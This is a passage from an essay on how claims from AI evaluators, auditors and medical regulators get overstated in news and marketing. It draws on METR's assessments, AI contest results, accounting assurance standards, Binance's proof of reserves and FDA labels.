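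The AP story restores the main limit in its seventh paragraph, where it quotes the phrase "well specified tasks." It later explains that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks that are harder to define. It also quotes METR's statement that Anthropic had made as much progress "on benchmarks" in the past year as in the two years before. The story never gives the range of 1.3 to 3, but readers of the full story would get a fair idea of what METR had found, unlike those who saw only the ABC News summary.

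Specialist writers changed the estimate too. Mowshowitz gives the range as "CI ~1.3x-3x", and most readers will take "CI" to mean a confidence interval. METR had judged that neither of those two figures would surprise it. The interval it calculated, 1.5 to 2.8, was for the benchmark index alone.

Mowshowitz also quotes Cotra's view that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", and puts "(METR)" after her name. Cotra works at METR, but she states in her post that her opinions do not represent the organization. In its review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR had only called it "plausible" that the company's July models had crossed the early-warning threshold.

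Even Cotra simplified the comparison. She wrote that progress had been about twice as fast as "over the previous twelve months", while METR's comparison period was about nineteen months. If progress was steady throughout those nineteen months, the two comparisons give the same result.

Other writers kept the limits. The EconoTimes headline, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), is narrower than "twice as fast" and easier to support. Brinsa attributed the estimate to "most METR staff who worked on the assessment", which allows for the disagreement among them. Bot Mutiny dropped "well-specified tasks" from its headline but ended with a section on what METR's report does not show.

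Cautious wording can also mislead. EconoTimes's summary line adds that METR "cited no decisive evidence" that AI had driven the gain. METR couldn't have cited much of its evidence, because Anthropic had redacted most of what METR found most informative. A reader could easily conclude that METR had no stronger evidence.

### From a score to an ability

Reporting a score as a medal is a mistake, but inferring a general ability from a score may be right. Lin and Cheng made a large inference of this kind when they wrote that Google's two contest results demonstrated a "profound leap in abstract problem-solving", and that the skills the ICPC needs are "the same skills" needed to design drugs or microchips. The ICPC had confirmed only that ten programs were correct. They also called the results a significant step towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what a skilled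 person can. iPhone in Canada had drawn a similar conclusion in July from the olympiad result alone.

Epoch AI argued in August 2025 that the olympiad had revealed little about new abilities, mainly because of bad luck with the problems. Epoch used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. The five problems the models solved were rated between 5 and 25, and the one they failed was rated 50. AI systems had already solved harder problems than those five. Google's Deep Think had solved one rated 30 in May, and the company's specialised AlphaProof system had solved one rated 40 at the 2024 olympiad.

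The contest had no problems rated between 25 and 50, so it couldn't distinguish a model that could just manage problems rated 30 from one that could manage 45. Both would have scored 35. The usual mix of two easy, two medium and two hard problems would have been more informative.

Epoch AI saw progress in reliability. The models had one submission per problem, and their five proofs contained no logical gaps. Reliability matters more as proofs get longer. If each step independently has a 99 per cent chance of being right, a 100-step proof has about a 37 per cent chance of containing no errors. At 99.9 per cent per step, that chance rises to about 90 per cent.

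Terence Tao, a UCLA mathematician and olympiad gold medalist, was more concerned with the test conditions. Scientific American cites his point on Mastodon that what AI can do depends on how people test it. Tao imagined a team leader who gives the students days instead of hours, rewrites the questions to make them easier to work with, lets the students work together and submits only their best solution. If no solution is good enough, the leader quietly withdraws. The students would still have written everything themselves, but a team that might miss bronze under normal rules could reach gold under these conditions.

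His argument applies most strongly to comparisons, whether between two companies or between a model and a student. It applies less to whether AI could solve these problems at all, which correct proofs settle as long as people didn't supply the ideas. Quiet withdrawal is a problem, though, because readers never hear about the companies that did badly.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, doubted that an olympiad medal shows research ability even in people. He recalled that when he arrived at Cambridge with his own medal, he was "in no position to help any of the research mathematicians there".

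People who took the 2025 scores as a sign of what was coming were largely right. In 2026, AI systems got full marks at the olympiad and solved open Erdős problems, including one that leading mathematicians had failed to solve. The reliability Epoch AI noticed in 2025 was probably a better clue than the medal threshold.

That is a good argument for treating contest results as evidence about where the field is going. They are weaker evidence about the particular model a company is announcing, because later systems made those discoveries. A wider test is more useful for judging that model. Epoch AI tested the version of Deep Think that Google had released to the public and concluded that it could be a helpful research assistant but showed limited creativity and sometimes struggled with citations. Buzzard's story is consistent with both views, since the undergraduate who couldn't help anyone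 later became a professor.

METR has had a similar problem with its best-known chart, which plots each model's "time horizon". This is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has an even chance of completing. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports that technology optimists cite the chart as a sign that AI will soon match people at most things, while people worried about safety cite it as a sign of approaching disaster. The tasks cover only programming and AI research, and they don't measure how many jobs AI could replace or how likely it is to take over.

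According to Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, posts on social media claimed that METR's findings applied to tasks in general, but METR's paper did not. Thompson quotes Sydney Von Arx, a member of METR's technical staff, as saying that people are "reading too much into the graph" in several ways. In its own note on the limitations, METR (2026) points out that all the tasks in its suite are self-contained, whereas most human projects that last months require collaboration. A model with a time horizon of several months might therefore still be unable to do a job that takes a team that long.

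### What studies of health news found

Medical researchers have measured this kind of change on a much larger scale. In *The Association between Exaggeration in Health Related Science News and Academic Press Releases*, Sumner and colleagues (2014) collected 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011. They compared each release with the journal article behind it and with the news stories that followed, 668 in all. They counted a claim as exaggerated if it was stronger than the one in the article.

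| Kind of exaggeration | Share of press releases | News stories, if the release exaggerated | News stories, if it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause claimed from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Results in animals applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Much of the exaggeration in the news was therefore already in the universities' press releases. The researchers found little evidence that exaggerated releases got more coverage. But they only observed what happened, so they couldn't show that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news. A journalist might have overstated an exciting study regardless of what the press office wrote.

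In *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage*, Yavchitz and colleagues (2012) looked for "spin", meaning a presentation that makes a treatment look more beneficial than the results justify, in reports of 70 clinical trials. They found it in the conclusions of 40 per cent of the articles' abstracts and 47 per cent of the press releases. Of the 41 trials that got news coverage, 21 had spin in the news. A press release was 5.6 times as likely to contain spin if the abstract did, so the researchers who wrote the abstracts seem to have been an important source.

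Adams and colleagues (2019) ran an experiment, *Claims of Causality in Health News*, to see whether better press releases lead to better news. Nine British press offices took part with 312 releases. The team chose releases at random, matching the headline and main claims to the strength of the evidence in some and adding to others an explicit statement about whether the study could show cause and effect. They then examined 2,257 news stories.

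Press offices did not always accept the suggested changes, which makes the results harder to interpret. In the groups as randomly assigned, 56 per cent of news headlines fitted the evidence when the team had tried to align the release with it, compared with 52 per cent otherwise. When the releases were grouped by their final content instead, the figures were 60 and 32 per cent. The second comparison is more relevant to the effect of wording, but it is not randomised, so the offices that accepted the changes may have differed in other ways.

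News stories repeated separate caveats less often. About 20 per cent included a caveat when the press release did, and almost none did when it didn't. This suggests that a limit is more likely to be repeated when it is part of the main claim than when it has its own sentence. News stories would probably repeat "gold-level score" more often than a note about what the IMO did not check.

The same trial did not support the worry that caution reduces attention. Releases were equally likely to get news coverage, at 55 per cent, whether or not the team had tried to align their claims. Bott and colleagues (2019) gave readers news stories with and without caveats, and stated the result in their title, *Caveats in Science-Based News Stories Communicate Caution without Lowering Interest*.

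### How far this applies to AI news

Reporters on AI also depend heavily on what companies give them. Brennen, Howard and Nielsen (2018), in *An Industry-Led Debate*, examined 760 articles about AI from six British news outlets and found that nearly 60 per cent were tied to industry products, initiatives or announcements. They looked at who set the subject of the coverage, not whether the wording stayed accurate. Nobody seems to have done for AI what Sumner and colleagues did for health, which would mean tracking a large number of claims from the outside evaluator to the company and then to the news.

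The closest match among the health findings is probably the inference from animals to people, which resembles the inference from a benchmark to real work. It was also the kind of exaggeration most strongly linked to the press release. Companies have a more direct commercial interest in their announcements than universities do, so their releases might well be more exaggerated, but reporters may also be more suspicious of them.

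The cases in this section only partly fit the health studies. Google's July post used the word "standard", but three of the four headlines still reported a win. The AP's first sentence was less precise than METR's text. More careful announcements would not have prevented either change.

An AI version of the Sumner study would also need a different baseline. A university press release usually accompanies a journal article, so researchers can measure exaggeration against the article. A company's announcement may be the only document, and the attestor's words may reach the public only as a quotation inside it, as Dolinar's confirmation did in July 2025. METR, by contrast, published its own assessment, so readers can compare the AP's sentence with it.

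## How accountants word what they did and did not check

METR could largely choose how to describe what it found at Anthropic. Accountants have less freedom because professional standards specify what their reports must contain and sometimes the wording.

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) publishes the two international standards that matter most here. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) covers assurance on anything other than past financial information. *International Standard on Related Services 4400 (Revised)* (2020), or ISRS 4400, covers work that ends without a conclusion. ISRS 4400 lists possible subjects such as airline passenger numbers, greenhouse gas emissions and lottery draws, so it could also cover an AI company's test results.

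### Three forms of report

A *level of assurance* is how much confidence the accountant's work justifies in the conclusion. ISAE 3000 has two levels. For *reasonable assurance*, the accountant does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an "acceptably low level", then gives a positive opinion, such as the standard's example "In our opinion, the entity has complied, in all material respects, with XYZ law." An error is material if it could affect readers' decisions. An ordinary audit of a company's accounts also gives reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute.

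For *limited assurance*, the accountant accepts a higher risk and does less work, perhaps relying more on questions to staff and testing fewer records. The accountant words the conclusion negatively, writing that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest a material breach of the law.

In an *agreed-upon procedures* engagement, the accountant carries out a list of steps agreed with the client and reports the findings from each, without giving an opinion or conclusion. Readers have to decide for themselves what the findings mean.

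The value of the negative wording depends on how much the accountant checked. Suppose 5 of a company's 100 records are wrong. An accountant who checks 5 records at random has about a 77 per cent chance of finding no errors, while one who checks 45 has about a 5 per cent chance. If they found no errors, both could truthfully write that nothing had come to their attention. ISAE 3000 therefore requires a limited assurance report to summarise the work and to state that the assurance is "substantially lower" than reasonable assurance would have been.

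US accountants have a similar scheme under the attestation standards of their professional body, the AICPA. They call reasonable assurance work an examination and limited assurance work a review. But "attestation" doesn't always mean assurance. *AT-C 215 Agreed-Upon Procedures Engagements*, a guide to one of the US standards, classes agreed-upon procedures as attestation even though the accountant gives no opinion. In ISAE 3000, an "attestation engagement" is always assurance, in which the accountant checks a measurement that somebody else made. A company that advertises an accountant's "attestation" could therefore have either an opinion or a list of findings.

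### The parts of a report

The standards also list what each report must include.

| Part | Assurance report (ISAE 3000) | Agreed-upon procedures report (ISRS 4400) |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | What the accountant examined | What the accountant applied the procedures to |
| Criteria | The rules the accountant judged by | No overall criteria, but a description of each procedure |
| Responsibilities | Who answers for the subject, who measured it and what the accountant's role was | The client has accepted that the procedures suit the purpose |
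| Work | A summary | Every procedure and its findings |
| Limits | Any significant limits on how well anyone can measure the subject | The work gives no assurance, and more procedures might have revealed other matters |
| Intended users | An addressee, and a warning if the criteria serve a special purpose | An addressee, the purpose, and a warning that the report may not suit another one |

An accountant can give separate conclusions on different parts of a subject, at different levels of assurance. For an AI result, the accountant could give reasonable assurance that the answers are correct and only limited assurance about the compute.

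If the accountant can't get enough evidence, even because the client blocks the work, ISAE 3000 gives three options: qualify the conclusion with the words "except for", decline to give one, or withdraw. The redactions in METR's assessment of Anthropic raised a different problem, because METR had seen the evidence that was withheld from its readers.

Under the standard, an accountant who reports orally or with a symbol, such as a badge on a website, should also make the written report readily available. The olympiad president confirmed Google's score without such a report.

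### Findings without a conclusion

Under ISRS 4400, accountants may usually write that they compared, inspected, recalculated or observed something. The standard warns against "we certify" and "we verify", because they imply an opinion, and against "test" or "evaluate" unless the report explains what the accountant did. Another accountant who followed the same steps should get equivalent results.

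The standard gives "review cost allocations to determine if they are reasonable" as an example of bad wording. Readers might take "review" to mean limited assurance, and accountants could disagree about what is reasonable. A sample engagement letter has a better procedure, with a yes-or-no answer for each contract. The accountant lists every contract worth more than $25,000, then checks the records to see whether at least three approved contractors bid for it.

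The weakness of this form is that the client helps decide what the accountant checks. An accountant must refuse the job if they know the procedures don't suit the purpose, for instance because the client chose them to bias readers. But the report must state that the accountant makes no representation about whether the procedures were appropriate, so readers have to judge that for themselves.

### Assets of 10 and debts of 12

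Suppose a company has assets of $10 million and debts of $12 million. It hires an accountant to confirm its assets, and the accountant finds $10 million. The report is true, but the company is insolvent. If it closed, its creditors would get on average about 83 cents for each dollar they were owed.

Adding only some of the debts to the procedures may not help. If the company has $10 million in assets and owes $9 million to customers and $3 million to a bank, its assets are 111 per cent of its customer debts but less than its total debts. The company could also borrow $2 million the night before the count and return it the next day. The accountant would then find $12 million in assets, and would notice the new loan only if the procedures covered all debts.

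An accountant giving reasonable assurance on whether the company could pay all its creditors would have to look for every significant debt, and would reach an adverse conclusion. The narrow report would read the same for a company with assets of $10 million and debts of $5 million, so it isn't evidence of insolvency either.

### Proof of reserves at Binance

Cryptocurrency exchanges hold coins for their customers, and a *proof of reserves* is meant to show that an exchange has those coins. After the exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, many of its competitors promised such reports. Binance, the largest exchange, hired the South African branch of the accounting firm Mazars to carry out agreed-upon procedures under ISRS 4400.

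Mazars's *Proof of Reserve ("POR") Report* (2022) covers only bitcoin, including tokens that represent it on other blockchains, as of 22 November 2022.

| | Bitcoin | Binance's holdings as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Held by Binance | 582,486 | |
| Owed to customers | 597,602 | 97% |
| Owed to customers, minus bitcoin lent to customers | 575,742 | 101% |

Binance had lent customers about 21,900 bitcoin. The more favourable figure of 101 per cent therefore depends on the borrowers repaying or their collateral covering the loans. Mazars obtained a list of that collateral from Binance's management, but its report doesn't give the totals.

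The evidence for the other figures varied in quality. Mazars looked up the balances on the public blockchains itself, which is a real test. It could ask Binance to move a specific amount at a specific time to show that it controlled the addresses. But for some addresses in everyday use, Mazars checked only that a website had labelled them as Binance's, and the website adds such labels on request.

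To check what Binance owed customers, Mazars inspected the scripts that extracted their balances, relied on management's explanation of the scripts' settings, and watched staff run them. It also combined the balances into a Merkle tree, which lets customers check that their own account is included in the total without seeing anyone else's.

Mazars was to report a difference between Binance's records and the blockchain only if it exceeded 1 per cent. One per cent of Binance's holdings was about 5,800 bitcoin, while the surplus behind the 101 per cent figure was only about 6,700.

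Mazars stated plainly that it gave no assurance and no opinion, but some of its other wording was less careful. Mazars described the report's purpose as giving customers "additional transparency and reassurance", and wrote that it had "ensured" the scripts were designed to produce a complete and accurate list. ISRS 4400 gives "we have ensured" as an example of a phrase that can imply an opinion.

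Nine days after the report's date, Mazars paused this work for all its crypto clients. CoinDesk (2022) quotes Mazars' concern about "the way these reports are understood by the public". In a statement quoted by NPR (2022), Mazars said the reports "do not constitute either an assurance or an audit opinion".

The concern was justified, because two months later Fortune's *Binance says full audit of balance sheet to be delayed* (2023) called the report an audit and said that Binance's assets exceeded its debt. Mazars had compared Binance's holdings of one kind of asset with what it owed customers in that asset, and had not looked at the company's other debts.

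Fortune also mentions an accounting professor who called the report "worthless", which is too harsh. The finding that more than 580,000 bitcoin existed at the listed addresses was useful, especially so soon after FTX had failed. The report couldn't establish that Binance was solvent, but nothing in it suggests that Binance was insolvent.

In March 2023, staff at the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, issued a general warning titled *Exercise Caution With Third-Party Verification/Proof of Reserve Reports* (2023). They wrote that such reports "do not provide any meaningful assurance", and that the procedures probably do not cover a company's debts or reveal whether it borrowed the assets. They added that the company's management can decide whether to publish the results. Mazars had gone further than this by examining debts to customers. But its report, like the others, covered only one point in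 time, so it could not show what happened to the bitcoin on 23 November.

An investor office at the SEC, the US securities regulator, has also warned about misleading labels. Its examples include "GAAP audit", which uses the name of the US accounting rules, and companies' claims of "successful" audits.

### SOC 2 reports

Business customers often ask an AI company for a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) report before trusting the company with their data. Lazzarotti explains in *The Delve Scandal* that these reports evaluate a company's internal controls over matters such as security, availability and privacy. A good report does not show that the company's AI gives correct answers.

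Under the AICPA's scheme, a SOC 2 report contains an accountant's opinion with reasonable assurance. A type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months.

Suppose a company has a rule that employees lose access to customer data on the day they leave. For a type 1 report, the accountant checks that the rule exists and would work if staff followed it. A company could get a clean type 1 report and then stop following the rule. For a type 2 report, the accountant also takes a sample of people who left during the period the report covers and checks when they lost access.

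SOC 2 reports are for customers, business partners and others who know enough about the system to understand them. Companies often share them only under a confidentiality agreement. The AICPA has a shorter form, SOC 3, for the general public. Limiting SOC 2 reports to informed readers makes misunderstanding less likely, but everyone else sees only a badge or a line on the company's website.

Companies often say they are "SOC 2 certified", but SOC 2 has no certificate. An accounting firm gives an opinion on controls that the company selected to meet the AICPA's criteria, and that opinion can be qualified or adverse. A company whose controls had failed could still truthfully say "we have a SOC 2 report". A more informative statement would name the firm and the service, and say that the firm examined the service's security controls from January to June and gave an unqualified opinion.

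Accountants may soon blur this distinction. The Journal of Accountancy reports that the AICPA is piloting an "assurance certification" for AI systems and agents with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and expects to launch it fully in early 2027. Readers will need to check whether the program produces an opinion, a certificate or both.

### The allegations against Delve

The start-up Delve sells software that helps companies complete compliance work quickly. In 2026, anonymous former customers writing as DeepDelver accused it in *Delve* of faking that work. Corporate Compliance Insights reports their claim that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical, including the grammatical errors. They also alleged that draft reports contained the auditor's tests and conclusions before clients had submitted any evidence. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused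 of fraud* (2026) also reports an allegation that the "US-based auditors" were shells for foreign certification mills.

Delve denies this in its *Response to Misleading Claims*, saying that it doesn't issue reports and that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and write the final opinions. It considers overlapping language normal because its clients adopt standard controls. The Tech reports that Delve's founders called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign".

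However, Delve removed substandard audit firms from its network and offered free re-audits, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's summary of a TechCrunch article. One of Delve's founders said the company "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards.

The near-identical reports are weaker evidence than they look, because start-ups that use the same cloud services and template would naturally describe their controls in similar words, and those descriptions could all be accurate. But if somebody wrote the auditor's conclusions before the auditor had seen any evidence, those conclusions did not result from an examination, even if the client's security was excellent.

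Delve says customers get a draft report to edit before the auditors independently test the controls. That would be unremarkable if the draft contained only a description of the company's system, but it is unclear from Delve's response whether it contained more.

The auditors' files could show what they checked, because ISAE 3000 requires records detailed enough for an experienced accountant with no connection to the job to understand what the auditor did and found. The US standards have a similar rule. Other accountants also review US firms' work, and Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes new guidance for those reviewers as the number of SOC 2 jobs grows.

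A licensed auditor can still be too close to the platform that brings in its clients. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility* warns that accountants may put their independence in doubt if they accept unrealistic deadlines, or if the platform promises clients a favourable result. It also quotes an expert who says that an accounting firm can be liable for false claims a third party makes on its behalf if the firm endorses them through action or inaction. AI evaluators have no equivalent duty to object when a company exaggerates their findings.

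### An expert's written consent

US securities law gives experts more control over how a company cites them. A company normally has to file a registration statement with the SEC before it sells shares to the public. If the statement names an accountant, engineer or other professional as having prepared or certified part of it, the Securities Act of 1933 requires the company to file that expert's written consent as well. SEC Rule 436 requires the same consent when the statement quotes or summarizes an expert's report.

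An expert who consents can be liable to investors for the part of the document attributed to them if it is materially false or misleading, but not for the rest. The expert has a defence if they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the statement, or if the company misrepresented what the expert wrote.

Under Rule 436, an accountant faces this liability for an audit opinion on annual accounts, but not for a review of quarterly figures, which gives only limited assurance.

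An AI evaluator would probably count as an expert if a company relied on its authority in this way, though lawyers could dispute this because AI evaluation is hardly an established profession. A company can avoid the question by making the claim on its own authority. In its registration statement, Anthropic based its claim to have met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress on its own expectations and rate of progress, not on METR's estimate, so the claim doesn't need METR's consent.

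The securities rule requires a company to get an expert's consent before using their name. Press releases don't require this consent, and in AI evaluation the company sometimes approves the expert's words instead, as METR's terms with OpenAI allowed.

### How readers understand the reports

Decades of standard wording have not closed the expectations gap. Auditors offer only reasonable assurance that a company's accounts contain no material fraud or error. In *Investor Views of Audit Assurance* (1994), Epstein and Geiger reported that 71 per cent of the American investors they surveyed wanted absolute assurance about material fraud, and 47 per cent wanted it about material errors.

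Readers are only partly at fault for the gap between what the public expects of auditors and what auditors do. Porter's (1993) *An Empirical Study of the Audit Expectation-Performance Gap* used a survey in New Zealand to divide the gap into three parts. About half came from duties that the public could reasonably expect of auditors but that the rules did not require, 34 per cent from unreasonable expectations, and 16 per cent from auditors who fell short of the existing rules. Clearer reports would mainly help with the unreasonable expectations. Closing the largest part of the gap would require auditors to do more work.

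Many users of audit reports also never read the wording. Gray and colleagues (2011), in *Perceptions and Misperceptions Regarding the Unqualified Auditor's Report*, held focus groups with bankers, analysts, investors and others. Participants valued the audit but tended to check only that the opinion was clean and perhaps which firm had signed it.

There is some evidence that readers respond to the level of assurance. In *Assurance of Sustainability Reports*, Hodge, Subramaniam and Stewart (2009) ran an experiment with Australian business students, who had more confidence in a sustainability report when the assurance was reasonable rather than limited and came from a leading accounting firm rather than a specialist consultant. The result doesn't show that the students understood how much less work limited assurance involves, and people in an experiment probably read more carefully than people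 skimming an announcement.

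## What approvals, registrations and oversight confirm in clinical trials

In a clinical trial, different bodies make separate decisions, often years apart, whereas an accountant can give several conclusions in one report, each with its own level of assurance. A company can cite any of the trial decisions, and a reader who sees only the word "approved" can't tell who approved what.

### Six decisions about a treatment

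Medical papers often name several of these bodies. *Modulation of the antidepressant effects of ketamine by the mTORC1 inhibitor rapamycin* describes a trial that gave 23 people the drug rapamycin or a placebo before ketamine, to test whether rapamycin changes ketamine's effect on depression. Ethics boards at Yale and a veterans' hospital approved the procedures, the trial had an entry on the registry ClinicalTrials.gov, and a data and safety monitoring board followed its progress. The researchers tested rapamycin's effect themselves, and none of these bodies had to decide whether it made a difference.

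| Body | What it confirms | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics committee | The risks are acceptable and participants can give informed consent | Whether the treatment works |
| Trial registry | An entry exists | Whether the trial is well designed, or even lawful |
| Data monitoring board | The trial should continue, change or stop | Usually, the final result |
| Regulator, before a trial | The trial may start | Whether the treatment works in people |
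| Regulator, approving a drug | The benefits outweigh the harms for a stated use | Whether the benefit is large, and which rare harms will emerge |
| Regulator, clearing a device | The device is equivalent to an older one | How good the older one is |

An ethics committee reads the plan and the consent form before anyone enrols. It may object to a poor design, because a trial that can't answer its question exposes people to risk for nothing. But it can properly approve a trial of a drug that turns out to be useless, since nobody knows beforehand whether the drug works.

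A monitoring board's recommendation to continue a trial is weak evidence that the drug works, even though the board has seen interim results. Suppose a board checks the results once, halfway through, using the common O'Brien–Fleming rule. It would stop the trial early only if the difference between the groups were so large that chance alone would produce it about five times in 1,000. A trial of a drug with no effect would therefore continue about 99.5 per cent of the time, unless the board also had a rule for stopping trials that are unlikely to succeed.

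In the US, a company that wants to test a new drug in people sends its plan and earlier data to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It can usually start after 30 days unless the FDA objects. Many people call this "FDA approval". For example, *Pay-to-participate stem cell clinical trials*, a post by California's stem-cell agency (CIRM), describes the agency's own trials as "FDA-approved". The post explains that the FDA had allowed researchers to test the treatments in people, but a patient skimming it could easily think that the FDA had approved the treatments themselves.

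Drug approval comes much later and means more, but not as much as many people assume. In *Presenting information for effective communication*, Woloshin and Schwartz define it as the FDA's belief that the benefit outweighs the harm for a particular use. It doesn't mean that the benefit is important or that the drug is very safe.

### Paid treatments on ClinicalTrials.gov

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) runs ClinicalTrials.gov, a registry that listed about 250,000 trials in 2017. *ClinicalTrials.gov, stem cells and 'pay-to-participate' clinical studies* (Turner, 2017) reported that US businesses were using the registry to promote stem-cell treatments that the FDA had not approved, through studies that patients paid to join. Turner found seven studies whose entries disclosed the charge, with labels such as "patient-funded", and 11 whose entries did not.

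One company planned to enrol 3,000 people with conditions as different as Parkinson's disease, emphysema and erectile dysfunction. It charged participants $6,000 or more, according to EuroStemCell's *U.S. Businesses using ClinicalTrials.gov to market unproven and unlicensed stem cell interventions*, but did not mention the fee in its ClinicalTrials.gov entry. At that price, full enrolment would bring in at least $18 million.

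The registry's disclaimer stated that a listing "does not reflect endorsement by the National Institutes of Health". Turner thought this "simply isn't sufficient", because patients, doctors and journalists use the site to find credible research. Some patients had already been injured at clinics that advertised through the registry. He wanted officials to check, before listing a study, that it had ethics approval and, where the law requires it, the FDA's permission to proceed.

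Turner accepted that screening would cost money. However, confirming that two permissions exist would take far less work than judging the science of every study. A reader who commented on CIRM's post argued that if an ethics committee had approved a bad trial, the committee was at fault, not the registry. That is a reasonable view of blame, but it doesn't help a patient who assumes that somebody at the NIH has read the entry.

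The FDA can allow a trial to charge patients to recover its costs, although most trials don't, so a charge doesn't prove that a study is a sham. But it does make it more important to know who checked the study. *Clinical use of autologous cell-based therapies in an evolving regulatory landscape* surveyed people treated with their own cells and found that 41 respondents had paid to join a trial. The paper presumes that most of the clinicians involved were running trials mainly to comply with regulations.

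The registry is still valuable because it records that a trial exists before anyone knows the result. *Responsible Translation of Stem Cell Research* (Fung, Yuan and colleagues, 2017) looked for the results of 1,052 novel stem-cell trials. Only 179 of the 393 completed trials had published any. Known stem-cell tourism clinics, which attract patients from abroad, had registered 48 trials and reported results for none of them. Nobody could have counted the missing results without an entry for each trial. AI developers have no such registry, so outsiders usually can't count the runs that a company left out.

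### Devices that the FDA has cleared

Many medical devices reach the US market without FDA approval. The maker submits a premarket notification, often called a 510(k), to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. If the FDA agrees, it clears the device.

Suppose an older scanner detects 80 per cent of tumours and a new one does about as well. Clearance confirms that the new scanner is roughly as good as the old one, but not that 80 per cent is enough or that the new scanner is an improvement.

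Under the US regulation *Misbranding by reference to premarket notification* (21 CFR 807.97), FDA clearance of a device is not the same as FDA approval. If a company cites its clearance in a way that suggests the FDA has approved the device, the regulation treats this as misleading and as misbranding. A company could break the rule by creating that impression, even without using the word "approved".

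The rule dates from 1977, and companies still break it. *Avoiding Misbranding* (2022), an article by the law firm Goodwin, discusses FDA warning letters to companies that claimed approval after a premarket notification or merely registering with the agency. Registration confirms even less than clearance, and a parallel rule covers it in almost the same words.

The FDA also lists a code number for each drug. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *What restrictions pertain to the use of the NDC*, a company may not use that number to imply approval or to represent a different drug. Meta similarly used an experimental model's rating to promote Llama 4 Maverick, but AI has no comparable rule.

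Some devices receive full premarket approval, which requires the maker to provide evidence of safety and effectiveness. US law once prohibited companies from mentioning even this approval in advertising. Congress repealed the ban in 1997, according to FDA's *Labeling Requirements*. The ban prevented exaggeration, but it also kept buyers from learning something true and useful. The current rules are better because a company can name the decision it received, as long as it doesn't present it as a different one.

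### The effect of the word "breakthrough"

An accurate official label can mislead people if its ordinary meaning is stronger than its official one. In 2012 Congress created the "breakthrough therapy" designation to speed up the development and approval of some drugs for serious diseases. The FDA gives it to drugs that preliminary evidence suggests may be much better than existing treatments, but in everyday English a breakthrough is a major advance that has already happened.

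Krishnamurti, Woloshin, Schwartz and Fischhoff (2015) tested how people understand the word "breakthrough". They recruited 597 US adults online, average age 36, and randomly gave each one of five descriptions of a drug. The descriptions were modelled on an FDA press release about a lung cancer drug that had won conditional approval because it shrank tumours. One gave only the facts, and two others each added a single word. AJMC's *Dissecting the Patient Perception of FDA's Breakthrough Designation* (2015) reports the results.

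| Description | Thought the drug "very" or "completely" effective | Thought the evidence "strong" or "extremely strong" |
|---|---|---|
| Facts only | 11% | 43% |
| Facts plus "promising" | 23% | 59% |
| Facts plus "breakthrough" | 25% | 63% |

The evidence was the same in all three. If the five groups were about equal in size, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the increase from 11 to 25 per cent is roughly 4 to 24 percentage points, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain. "Promising" had almost as much effect as "breakthrough", so the more modest adjective barely helped.

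The last two descriptions explained that the drug's approval "may be contingent" or "is contingent" on further evidence. These explanations reduced the share of people who wrongly believed the drug had been proven to save lives.

The best-known result is also the hardest to interpret. Participants chose between two drugs for a deadly condition, and 92 per cent picked the one that the FDA called a "breakthrough". The other had shown "some early promise" but had not been shown to improve survival or symptoms. Both descriptions could fit the same drug, but participants were told about the lack of proof only for the second. Even someone who knew exactly what "breakthrough" means could reasonably prefer the drug with no stated weakness.

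A survey of doctors avoided this problem by also asking directly what the word means. More than 75 per cent wrongly thought it indicated high-quality evidence that a drug was more effective than approved treatments, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *What Do Doctors Know About FDA Drug Approval Standards* (2016). If most doctors misread a label they see at work, companies shouldn't assume that specialist readers know what an AI evaluator's terms mean.

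### What people think approval means

Schwartz and Woloshin ran an experiment in 2011 with 2,944 adults from a national research panel. Global Family Doctor's *Communicating uncertainties about prescription drugs to the public* reports that 39 per cent wrongly believed the FDA approves only "extremely effective" drugs. A quarter believed it approves only drugs without serious side effects.

The participants then chose between two cholesterol drugs, one shown to reduce heart attacks and the other shown only to lower cholesterol. Lower cholesterol is a *surrogate outcome*, a measurement researchers use in place of the result patients care about. Participants also chose between two heartburn drugs with the same known benefits and harms, one newly approved and the other approved eight years earlier.

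One group of participants got no explanation. A second group read that improving a surrogate outcome doesn't always benefit patients, and that it takes time to establish whether a new drug is safe. A third group read the same explanation and got advice on which kind of drug to ask for.

| Choice | No explanation | Explanation | Explanation and advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol drug shown to reduce heart attacks | 59% | 71% | 71% |
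| Older heartburn drug | 34% | 53% | 53% |

The explanations were short. The one about surrogates had 23 words, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Characterizing and Communicating Uncertainty in the Assessment of Benefits and Risks* (2014). The report gives confidence intervals of 7 to 18 percentage points for the cholesterol choice and 13 to 24 for the heartburn choice. Adding advice made no difference, so telling people what had not yet been established was enough.

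After reading the explanation, 29 per cent still chose the cholesterol drug with the weaker evidence. The experiment measured which drugs people chose, so it doesn't show how many changed their minds about what approval means. Everyone in those groups also saw the explanation, whereas news stories often leave out such caveats.

Surrogate endpoints are common even among drugs the FDA has approved. *Premarket Pivotal Trial End Points and Postmarketing Requirements for FDA Breakthrough Therapies* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2024) covers 157 approved uses of breakthrough drugs. The main trials used surrogates for all of the accelerated approvals, which the FDA grants on preliminary evidence, and for 58 per cent of the ordinary approvals. The FDA required a follow-up study for only 7 per cent of the ordinary approvals that relied on surrogates.

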